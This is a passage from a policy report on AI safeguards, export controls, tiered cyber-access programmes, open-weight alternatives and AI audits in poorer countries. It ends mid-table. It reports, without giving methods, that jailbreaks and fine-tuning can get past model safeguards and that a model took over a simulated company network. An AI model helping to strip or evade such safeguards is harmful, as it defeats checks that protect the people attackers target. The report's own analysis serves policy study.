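
The safeguards can also block legitimate work. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, so the safeguards lowered the score by less than one point. A clinic whose staff often ask about dangerous infections might see more refusals than this result suggests. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users of the earlier Fable 5 had complained that its safeguards were too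 broad.

Monitoring also makes these models harder for some deployers to use. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. A clinic whose national law forbids sending health records abroad would have to remove patients' details first, as Penda does, or use another model.

No developer can promise that its safeguards cannot be bypassed. Outside testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. None found a universal "jailbreak" (a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities), but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It therefore tries to make each jailbreak narrow or difficult to develop, and to catch misuse through monitoring. Each fix protects every customer, including those with no security staff.

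### What the EU's code covers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who follow the code comply with the Act. The safety chapter is for developers of "systemic risk" models, currently those trained with more than 10^25 calculations (CSET, Georgetown University, 2025).

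Before releasing such a model, a developer must examine four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It then tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. If a risk is above the limit, the developer must reduce it and repeat the assessment before release. Each developer chooses its own limits, so two signatories could make different decisions about equally dangerous models.

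The table applies the code to the district clinic that rents an AI tool from a local software firm, and adds four tasks that a developer cannot do remotely.

| Measure | Does it travel with the service? |
|---|---|
| Test the model for large-scale risks | Yes, but the tests may not resemble the clinic's work |
| Hold back a model that exceeds the risk limits | Yes |
| Clean the training data, shape the model's behaviour, control access | Yes |
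| Protect the model from theft and tampering | Yes |
| Monitor the model after release and report serious incidents | Partly: someone must tell the developer about problems in the clinic |
| Give documents to firms that build on the model (from the code's transparency chapter) | Only as far as the software firm |
| Decide whether the tool suits the clinic | No |
| Have a trained person review its advice | No |
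| Test it on local patients and records | No |
| Handle patients' complaints | No |

The measures that pass most reliably down the supply chain deal with catastrophes and deliberate misuse. The code gives a clinic much less protection against its most likely problem, bad advice about an ordinary patient. The AI Act's definition of a systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). If a model misread notes that mix English and Swahili, and the fault appeared only in East African clinics, it would seem to fall outside the definition, however many patients it harmed.

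The documents might help the software firm find such a fault. Signatories must send up-to-date information about a model within 14 days of a request from a "downstream provider". Kyrychenko and colleagues exclude firms that only put an interface on an unmodified model from this category. The clinic would not qualify, but the software firm in the example probably would if the developer extended this service to firms outside Europe, because the firm built the model into a record-keeping program.

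A health ministry would find it hard to check the developer's work. Signatories must show their safety framework to the EU's AI Office, but CSET notes that they only have to publish summaries of the framework and of their model reports in limited cases. The ministry would have to rely on a European regulator that has no duty to the ministry's patients.

Clinics could share some of the local work. A software firm could coach staff at many clinics at once, as Penda did at its own, but someone would have to pay for the coaching.

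### Who may use a hosted model

A customer must first be in a country the developer serves. OpenAI lists Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and Burundi among the countries where firms can build on its models. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* includes Burundi and Chad but not Afghanistan. Burundi is one of the world's poorest countries, so poverty and weak regulation do not by themselves keep a country off either list.

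Anthropic attributes its exclusions to legal, regulatory and security risks. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company said it was particularly concerned about companies from places such as China that obtained access through subsidiaries elsewhere. A software firm in a permitted country could therefore have difficulty getting access if a Chinese company controlled it, whatever its own safety record.

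A firm can also lose its account because of where its customers are. OpenAI may block or suspend anyone who offers its services in a country not on its supported list. If a software firm sold a record-keeping program that uses OpenAI's models to one clinic in such a country, all its other clinics could lose the service.

For some models and features, OpenAI also checks who the customer is. According to its *API Organization Verification*, it asks businesses for details that match their official records, and individuals for an original identity document from a supported country. One person can verify only one account or organisation, so a consultant who ran AI tools for ten clinics could not personally verify all ten. OpenAI does not explain individual refusals or let its staff override them, although some applicants can appeal or try again. Rejected customers keep the access they already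 had.

The companies' usage rules still apply after these checks. Even approved security specialists may not use Claude for extortion, election interference, attacks that overload a website or the mass destruction of data, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic can reduce or end a specialist's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. When the account belongs to a software firm, a ban would also affect clinics that had done nothing wrong, much as a whole group of growers could lose its certificate because one farm failed badly.

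### The June withdrawal

Anthropic received a letter from the US government on 12 June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export Mythos or Fable or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

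Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter did not detail its concern, so outsiders could not judge which account was right.

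The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Under the letter, remote access to a model counted as an export. The letter relied partly on rules about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

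Access returned in stages that favoured American organisations. On 26 June the department exempted "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. For a few days, a Kenyan engineer at one of those companies could use Mythos 5 while a bank in Nairobi could not. The government then lifted the remaining controls, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available again worldwide and Mythos 5 to its approved users.

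A clinic whose tool ran on an older Claude model would have noticed no change. If its software firm had moved the tool to Fable 5, however, the firm would have had to switch models overnight, and any tests on local patients would not have covered the replacement. The firm could prepare by keeping a second model tested and ready, but this would add to the fixed costs that already burden small firms most.

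The same problem could affect more links in the chain next time. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, the letter's reasoning could extend to other companies whose foreign customers receive AI output over the internet. A reseller and a local software firm might then each need permission to pass on the same model. On a narrower reading, the government was concerned only with these models' ability to support attacks, so the restrictions would not reach a tool that checks health records.

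Americans lost access in June largely because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality. It now collects identity documents or business registration details from users of its restricted models. These records could let it keep American customers connected if the government issued a similar order, but they would also make it easier to cut off only foreigners, which would give American customers less reason to object.

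### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that, before GPT-5.6 was released, two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to offer it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios describes this as the first such request before a release. Quartz (2026) reports that the initial group had 20 partners and that, according to a memo from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, the government was approving them one by one.

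OpenAI agreed to the limited release but objected to making it the usual practice, because that would keep the best tools from users, developers and businesses. It expected to make the models generally available within weeks. A short delay would matter little to a clinic with a working tool, but more to a bank that needed the new model to find flaws in its software before criminals did.

The rules for future releases remain unclear. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government finalised a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in August but did not publish it. In June, Anthropic had promised to let federal agencies test its models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale might help the government respond to a minor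 jailbreak without withdrawing a whole model. Until the framework is public, a foreign software firm cannot know what would cause another withdrawal or plan for it.

### Models for approved organisations

Anthropic was already limiting access before the government intervened. It announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

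Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which reproduces a press report, names 14 of the countries where partners are based. India is the only one that is not high-income. Many partners supply software or infrastructure to other countries, so the benefits extend beyond the countries where partners are based. Still, almost none of the named countries resembles the district clinic's.

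Anthropic has since widened access. Under rules updated on 6 October 2026, security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to Mythos and to versions of its other models that have fewer cybersecurity restrictions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, checking flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
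| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main proof | Identity, a description of the work, basic security controls | Stronger controls, background checks, evidence of experience | Authority to test such systems, and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

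A small bank could meet most of the requirements for the first level. An independent researcher in Nairobi with a passport and a paid account could also apply. But from 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require sign-in methods that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. A bank with one computer technician might need outside help to make these changes.

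A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with suitable qualifications and evidence of recent work. These conditions are easier for a Kenyan firm to meet than mandatory accreditation would be, though two qualified testers may be hard to find.

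Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. American officials would therefore help decide whether a foreign central bank could use this level to test its own payment system. Anthropic says most operators of critical systems do not need this level for defence.

Eligibility for the programme can also depend on how a customer buys Claude. African organisations that buy it through Cassava use Amazon Bedrock, where the programme is currently open only to organisations exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rule. An African bank could instead apply through a direct Anthropic account, if it could afford and manage one.

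OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants must describe their organisation and intended work, and supply more information if asked. For its restricted biology tools, OpenAI also requires applicants to prove their identity, their connection to an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf.

It is not known how applicants from poorer countries fare. Anthropic's rules for the programme do not list eligible countries or give approval or refusal figures by country. None of the named Glasswing countries is low-income, but this does not show whether anyone in a low-income country applied. Banks can also be excluded without an official refusal, since a bank with nobody who can use the tool may never apply.

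### Why restrict access

Restricting a model makes most sense when attackers could use it sooner or more effectively than defenders. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain that cyberattackers may have an advantage because they need only one way into a bank, which must protect every system all the time. Giving both sides the same tool at once could therefore leave the bank worse off.

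The bulletin cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent of expert-level hacking tasks. In some attempts at a separate 32-step exercise, it took over an entire simulated company network. A criminal with such a tool would need much less skill than before.

Early access gave defenders time to repair software. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed about six times as many security bugs per month after the Mythos announcement as before. Small organisations benefit from this work without joining a programme, because a clinic that updates its browser gets the same repairs as a large hospital.

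The advantage does not last long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks after Mythos Preview, solved 71.4 percent of the same expert tasks. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Restriction is therefore most useful if defenders use the extra months to fix the software that everyone depends on.

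### Small banks as targets

The benefits of that time are uneven. In early June, before access widened, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for cybersecurity. Computer Weekly reports that British banks received Mythos at the end of April. MyBroadband reports that most South African firms had not received it, though its article relies partly on a security company with products to sell.

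The International Monetary Fund, which does not have that commercial interest, also warned that developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses," as quoted in Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026) applied this concern to microfinance lenders, mobile money companies and community banks. In April it found no clear plan for extending Glasswing's protection to them.

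Cheaper attacks could make these small organisations worth attacking for the first time. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack using Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing. It would cost about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. The table shows a criminal's profit or loss on each attempt against a small lender, assuming a successful attack brings in $20,000. The success rates are invented.

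| Model used | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Average gain | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 | 1 in 20 | $1,000 | −$9,000 to −$4,000 |
| Other leading models | $1,000–2,000 | 1 in 20 | $1,000 | −$1,000 to $0 |
| Cheapest models | $50–100 | 1 in 100 | $200 | $100 to $150 |

In this example, keeping Mythos from criminals does not protect the small lender, because only the cheapest model is worth using against it. The best model is a greater threat to a large bank, which has millions to lose and stronger defences. Restriction could therefore protect the large bank better than the small lender, unless the small lender's software was also repaired.

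The lender could use a restricted model to test its own defences with Anthropic's approval. A full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text by which developers charge. At Mythos 5.2's current prices, a test of that size would cost $800 to $4,000, depending on the shares of input and output. Monthly tests would cost $9,600 to $48,000 a year, or about $2 to $10 for each of 5,000 borrowers.

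Fixing the flaws that the tests found might be harder than paying for the tests. Anthropic says the main constraint is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, not discovering them. Aldasoro and colleagues count almost 20 newly published critical flaws a day in the spring of 2026, compared with about 10 a day from 2022 to 2025. They caution that growth in the software industry also raises this number. Whatever the cause, a lender's only technician would have more updates to consider.

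Many small banks depend on a shared supplier, which exposes them to a common risk but also offers a practical way to protect them. In July 2024 criminals attacked a technology company that served small banks across rural India, disrupting payments at nearly 300 institutions. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved company in that position could use Mythos to check its own products and infrastructure without seeking separate approval for each bank. The banks would receive safer software even if they could not have joined the programme themselves.

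A local security firm could also test several banks' systems, but it would need separate approval from Anthropic to use its access for customers. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and the firm must give the banks finished work, not direct use of the model. Rules that OpenAI published when its programme covered GPT-5.5 did not allow approved firms to extend their access to customers at all. That restriction reduces the chance of misuse by someone OpenAI has not checked, but each small bank would have to apply on its own and find someone able to do the work.

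## Open-weight models as the alternative to hosted ones

A bank or clinic that cannot get a hosted model, or would rather not depend on one, can use an open-weight model without applying to anyone. Kenyan growers who lost their certified buyers could turn to brokers and less demanding exporters, who usually paid less. Open-weight models are a better fallback than those buyers were, because they are often cheap and nearly as good as hosted models. They raise m_o, the value of the next best option in the participation condition, which gives users less reason to meet a costly requirement. Many of these users would have chosen an open-weight model anyway, so their choice does not show that safety requirements drove them away.

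### A few months behind, at a lower price

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the release of the first public closed model with the same score on a common index. For Kimi, that model was Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days before 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until a new open model appears (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November), and the measure excludes laboratories' unreleased models.

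How much a firm saves by using an open model depends on which hosted model it would otherwise use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the price of the best open model at 60 percent of the closed leader's, but one of its charts gives a figure of 30 percent of the price of Fable 5. List prices can also mislead, because some models use more tokens for the same job. In test results quoted by Willison (2026), the average task cost $0.94 with Kimi K3, $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8. At those rates, switching to Kimi K3 would save a firm about a tenth of its costs with GPT-5.6 Sol, or almost half of its costs with Claude Opus 4.8.

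A clinic could not run Kimi K3 on its own computer, because the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor (GPU) scores 23 points below. Yet *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads it tracks. A clinic with its own machine is probably much more than three months behind.

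A small clinic's own machine could also cost more than a subscription. If a suitable machine costs $30,000, lasts three years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year, the total is $20,000 a year. That is about 4 cents a visit across all of Penda's visits, but $2 a visit for a clinic with 10,000 visits a year. The small clinic would do better to rent an open model from a company that hosts it.

The supply of open-weight models isn't guaranteed either. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, and The Wire China reports that Alibaba's latest Qwen models are closed. Nobody can withdraw the weights already in circulation, but they will become outdated if developers stop publishing new ones.

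### Who is responsible for a downloaded model

"Using an open model" can mean three different arrangements, and each puts someone else in charge of safety.

| How the clinic gets the model | Who can filter and monitor its use | Who can cut the clinic off |
|---|---|---|
| Its software firm downloads the model | The software firm | Only the software firm |
| It rents the model from a hosting company | The hosting company and the software firm | The hosting company, though others may offer the same model |
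| It uses the developer's own service, such as DeepSeek's chatbot | The developer | The developer |

An open-weight model comes without the developer's filters and account monitoring. It does come with its training to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove that training. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A local software firm that downloads a model therefore takes over most of the safety work described in the previous section, often in a country where no law requires it.

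The firm can also fix the model itself. If the model misread notes that mix English and Swahili, the firm could retrain it on local examples without waiting for the developer. Retraining takes skill, and Fulcrum argues that Southeast Asian countries need to build their own capacity to adapt Chinese models to local conditions.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish their models from its documentation duty, provided that the weights, architecture and usage information are public and the model does not pose systemic risk. These developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that the models people can run on their own machines may fall below the thresholds for the most substantial duties.

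Firms that use open models get less relief. Article 2 excludes openly licensed AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the disclosure rules. The screening firm with a German customer would have the same duties with a downloaded model as with a rented one, and it might have to meet them without the developer's documentation. A firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification is significant. Gomes sees a blind spot in this rule, because removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant. A deployer of the modified model could still face a claim under the EU's revised product liability directive.

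Safety tests have found large differences between developers. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the result is better evidence of how DeepSeek trained its models at the time than of the effect of openness. The evaluation also comes from a government that competes with China, where DeepSeek is based.

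Hosting a model does not fully protect its safeguards either. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which further training weakened the safeguards of both Meta's open Llama-2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hosting still carries less risk, since the company that hosts a model can inspect the training data a customer sends and close the customer's account.

### Counting the users

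Microsoft used anonymised data about its own products to estimate DeepSeek's use by country in late 2025, and found it two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Press accounts of the report give different market shares. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* gives DeepSeek 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe, while ClickOrlando (2026) gives 11 to 14 percent for a group of African countries that includes both.

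Neither figure is strong evidence about the use of downloaded models. Microsoft's method counts people who use AI products, so it probably reflects DeepSeek's free chatbot, which DeepSeek hosts, and would miss a server in Addis Ababa running a downloaded copy. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek was often popular where Chinese phones had it as the default chatbot. Even the total number of AI users is uncertain. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, contrasts the 97.5 percent, which comes from a survey of online adults, with another report's 8.7 percent.

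Estimates of how widely Chinese models are used in South Korea depend heavily on the measure. Microsoft found minimal use of DeepSeek there, but Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports that 49.3 percent of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August were built on Chinese ones, up from 1.2 percent in 2023. The increase does not show that anyone had left a hosted model, because South Korean developers had mostly switched to Chinese open models from another country's open models.

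Worldwide download figures have the same limitation. By March 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models and 723 million of American ones, sorting models by the maker's country, not the user's. Automated software tests can download the same model many times, while a company that copies it to its own servers may add only one download. Fortune (2026) reports that the 3 billion downloads Alibaba announced for Qwen in August cover six months, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that they cover Qwen's whole history.

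OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Its figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate the overall share of open models.

The best evidence for South Asia is Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 192 of them in that region. Open models were ahead of closed ones there, as they were everywhere except South America and Western Europe. The survey has no separate figures for Africa or Southeast Asia. Open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because the tools for running them were worse.

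### Why firms choose open models

Cost is the reason for choosing open-weight models that has the strongest evidence. In Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026), Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan startup, says most clients choose Chinese models, largely because they cost less and need fewer GPUs, which are scarce in Kenya. *Indian Companies Increasingly Turn To Chinese LLMs* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that Indian companies use Chinese models to control costs. Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state and the Indian report is second-hand, but companies with easy access to American models make the same choice. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, called Qwen good, fast and cheap, according to Fortune (2025).

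Language support also affects the choice of model. The developers of Sunflower, a Ugandan system that gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages, tested models from Meta and Google but built it on Qwen. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) reports that Qwen handled Ugandan languages better. The developers later used Google's Gemma for newer work. allAfrica attributes this to Sunflower having given answers favourable to Beijing and avoided sensitive questions, while Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, emphasises that Gemma needs less computing, fits on phones and can handle speech. Both reasons may have contributed. Gemma is also open-weight, so the developers changed supplier without moving to a hosted model.

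Some firms want to control their data, which is a good reason to download a model. A bank that runs a model on its own servers can keep identity documents and account records there, whereas using DeepSeek's chatbot would send them to another company. Many firms mix models. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses the Chinese model GLM to sort data and answer some customer questions, and Western models for complex or sensitive work.

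In Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that the June withdrawal made many governments more anxious to secure their own supply of AI. This is one expert's impression, but there is firmer evidence that people who cannot use American services go elsewhere. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. However, the obstacles to using American services in those countries have more to do with foreign policy than with AI safety.

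There is little evidence that firms choose open models to avoid safety rules. *Los modelos de código abierto ganan terreno en Asia-Pacífico* (2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet, reports that ReN3, a Singapore company that serves finance, law and health care, adopted Qwen. Its customers' regulators can make the same demands whichever model it uses. In Mozilla's survey, 39 percent of South Asian developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models, the highest share of any region, which suggests that those developers were not using open models to escape compliance. But firms that do want to avoid a rule have little reason to tell a reporter, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence against this motive than it seems.

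The timing is also evidence against safety rules being the main cause. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025, days before the AI Act's duties on model developers began and almost a year before the June withdrawal.

A firm with 50,000 tasks a year would pay $47,000 with Kimi K3 and about $90,000 with Opus 4.8, so it would save about $43,000 by choosing Kimi K3 even without any safety rule. If a new requirement added $2,000 a year to the price of the hosted service, it would account for about 4 percent of the resulting difference. The firm's use of an open model is therefore not enough to show that safety rules caused fragmentation. To show that, a study would have to find firms that left a hosted model after a requirement took effect and compare them with similar firms that did not face it.

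### Could restriction make AI less safe?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can undermine safety. Few countries have the computers to train an advanced model, or even to run one. By one count Gomes cites, only 39 countries had public cloud centres, and only 30 of those offered GPUs. Open models are one of the few ways other countries can build their own AI. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, depend more on foreign clouds and move to providers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit them.

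The argument depends on how many people move and how much more harm they then do. Suppose a restriction pushes some users out of a supervised service, where each causes an average harm of h_s. A share d of them move to an unsupervised model, where the average harm is h_u, and the rest stop. The restriction increases total harm if

d × h_u > h_s

If unsupervised use were three times as harmful as hosted use, the restriction would increase total harm once more than a third of the displaced users switched to open-weight models. If unsupervised use were only slightly more harmful, nearly all of them would have to switch before total harm increased.

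Gomes gives some evidence that people work around restrictions. A criminal network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited public AI tools. Neither example involves people switching to open-weight models because of a safety restriction, and neither measures the harm they did afterwards.

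The case for restriction is strongest where a few people could do great damage and no substitute exists yet. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open model for hacking tasks, GLM-5.3, with the closed frontier. During that lag, an attacker who is refused the best hosted model has nothing equally good to download, so d is close to zero for that level of ability, and defenders can use the time to repair software. Publishing the hosted model's weights would end the delay permanently. Gomes has the better argument for a tool that checks health records, because a clinic that loses it can find a substitute the same day and may run it with fewer safeguards.

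### Carrying requirements into this market

A developer could write safety conditions into a model's licence, but most have no commercial reason to, because they want as many people as possible to build on their models. MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026) finds that 71.5 percent of the 1,000 most downloaded models have permissive licences, which allow almost any use. A stricter licence would be hard to enforce, since the developer cannot see what a clinic does with its copy and would have to sue in the clinic's country.

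Websites that distribute models could require safety documents before listing a model. This would help software firms choose between models, and one website could apply the same rule to thousands of them. But a developer that disliked the rule could publish elsewhere, for instance on China's ModelScope, and the website can't control how the files are used once someone has downloaded them.

Companies that host open models are a more promising way to reach small clinics, which can seldom afford their own machines. A host can filter requests, keep logs and replace a faulty model for every customer, much as a frontier developer can. A health ministry or large funder could require these safeguards in its contracts. Cassava, which already sells both Claude and open models to African organisations, could apply one set of safeguards to both. But several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer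 who finds one host's checks too expensive can switch to another and keep the same tool.

Some of those hosts will be Chinese. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the technology around them and make customers dependent on it. Huawei already has data centres across Africa. A requirement written in Washington or Brussels would have little influence over a clinic that rented Qwen from a Chinese cloud company.

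Gomes proposes building the controls into new AI chips. Each chip would contain a tamper-proof security unit that keeps signed records of large training runs, ties copies of the most capable models to approved machines and checks in regularly with an oversight body. Regional bodies such as the African Union could carry out the checks, so that rich countries would not control them alone.

This would take years, because existing chips would stay in use and a handful of companies, mainly Nvidia and TSMC, would have to cooperate. The first rule would also fail to stop people from removing a model's safeguards, because it covers only training runs above a certain size and, by Gomes's own argument, removing safeguards takes very little computing. The second rule is meant for models near the frontier, so it would mostly not apply to the small models that clinics can run themselves. Chips also could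 not detect whether a tool had misread a patient's notes.

The separate market may also acquire its own rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the worldwide use of Chinese open models strengthens China's bid to lead in drafting international AI rules through WAICO, the World AI Cooperation Organization. A clinic that moved to Qwen to save money could later find that its model comes with a second set of requirements written by different governments.

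## Development funders that can require AI audits

A welfare ministry that uses AI to score families has no foreign customers who could set conditions on that use, and neither do many public hospitals and local agencies. The most powerful outsider in their supply chain is often the development bank, aid agency or foundation that paid for the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that these funders should make independent evaluation a condition of funding, because few governments in the Global South require it.

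They write for the Eticas Foundation, the nonprofit arm of a company that sells AI audits, and Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithm auditors. They disclose both affiliations, but their argument still warrants some caution because the rule they propose would bring work to firms like theirs, and much of their evidence comes from Eticas's own audits.

### Counting the audits

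Galdon Clavell and Magaard define an audit as a structured, independent assessment of a specific system that is in use or nearly so. The audit must examine the system's training data, behaviour or effects and produce documented findings. The definition includes second-party audits, which auditors carry out for an organisation involved with the system, and third-party audits, which outsiders carry out. It excludes journalism and studies of a whole country's readiness for AI.

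They count fewer than twenty evaluations in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or between ten and fifteen on the strictest definition. The table lists the main ones they name.

| Evaluation | Number | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Laura, a hospital warning system in Brazil | 1 | Full report |
| Eticas audits of a child-welfare model and a job-matching system in Latin America | 2 | Neither report |
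| University audit of a teenage-pregnancy predictor in Salta, Argentina | 1 | Academic paper |
| Court-ordered examination of facial recognition in Buenos Aires | 1 | Main findings |
| Academic tests of commercial face and speech software in India | 3 | Academic papers |
| Assessments of Chilean public systems by GobLab, a university laboratory | More than 12 | Summaries |
| Eticas assessments with the German aid agency GIZ in Africa and Asia-Pacific | 13 | The method, with examples |

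The first five rows contain six published audits, and including the last two would bring the total above thirty. "Fewer than twenty" is therefore a rough figure that depends on what counts as an assessment. The number is small by any of these counts, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

They contrast their count with the 234 public-sector algorithms that Sebastián Smart's 2024 inventory documented in Latin America alone. Dividing the two numbers would not give an audit rate, because they cover different regions and nobody knows how many of the 234 are still in use.

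### Robot Laura

Robot Laura warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. Its developer trained the general model on about 121,000 hospital stays to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, using the patient's vital signs, age, sex, ward and length of stay. Staff at each hospital then choose the score at which the system raises an alert.

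*Robô Laura* (2021) is an audit that the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned from Eticas. The auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff, reviewed the handling of personal data, and compared the system's predictions with what happened to 2,874 patients at one hospital in 2020. Among the adults, the system flagged 818 patients and missed 23 of the 421 who died. About half of those it flagged survived, which may be a reasonable trade-off for missing so few deaths.

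The auditors mainly criticized the system for underestimating the risk to women aged 18 to 39. They recommended that hospitals warn their staff about this, although their own figures give little support for the warning.

| Patients | Deaths | Deaths missed | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–39 | 12 | 1 | 28 | 39% |
| Men 18–39 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 68% |
| Women 40–59 | 52 | 4 | 114 | 42% |
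| Men 40–59 | 60 | 2 | 102 | 57% |

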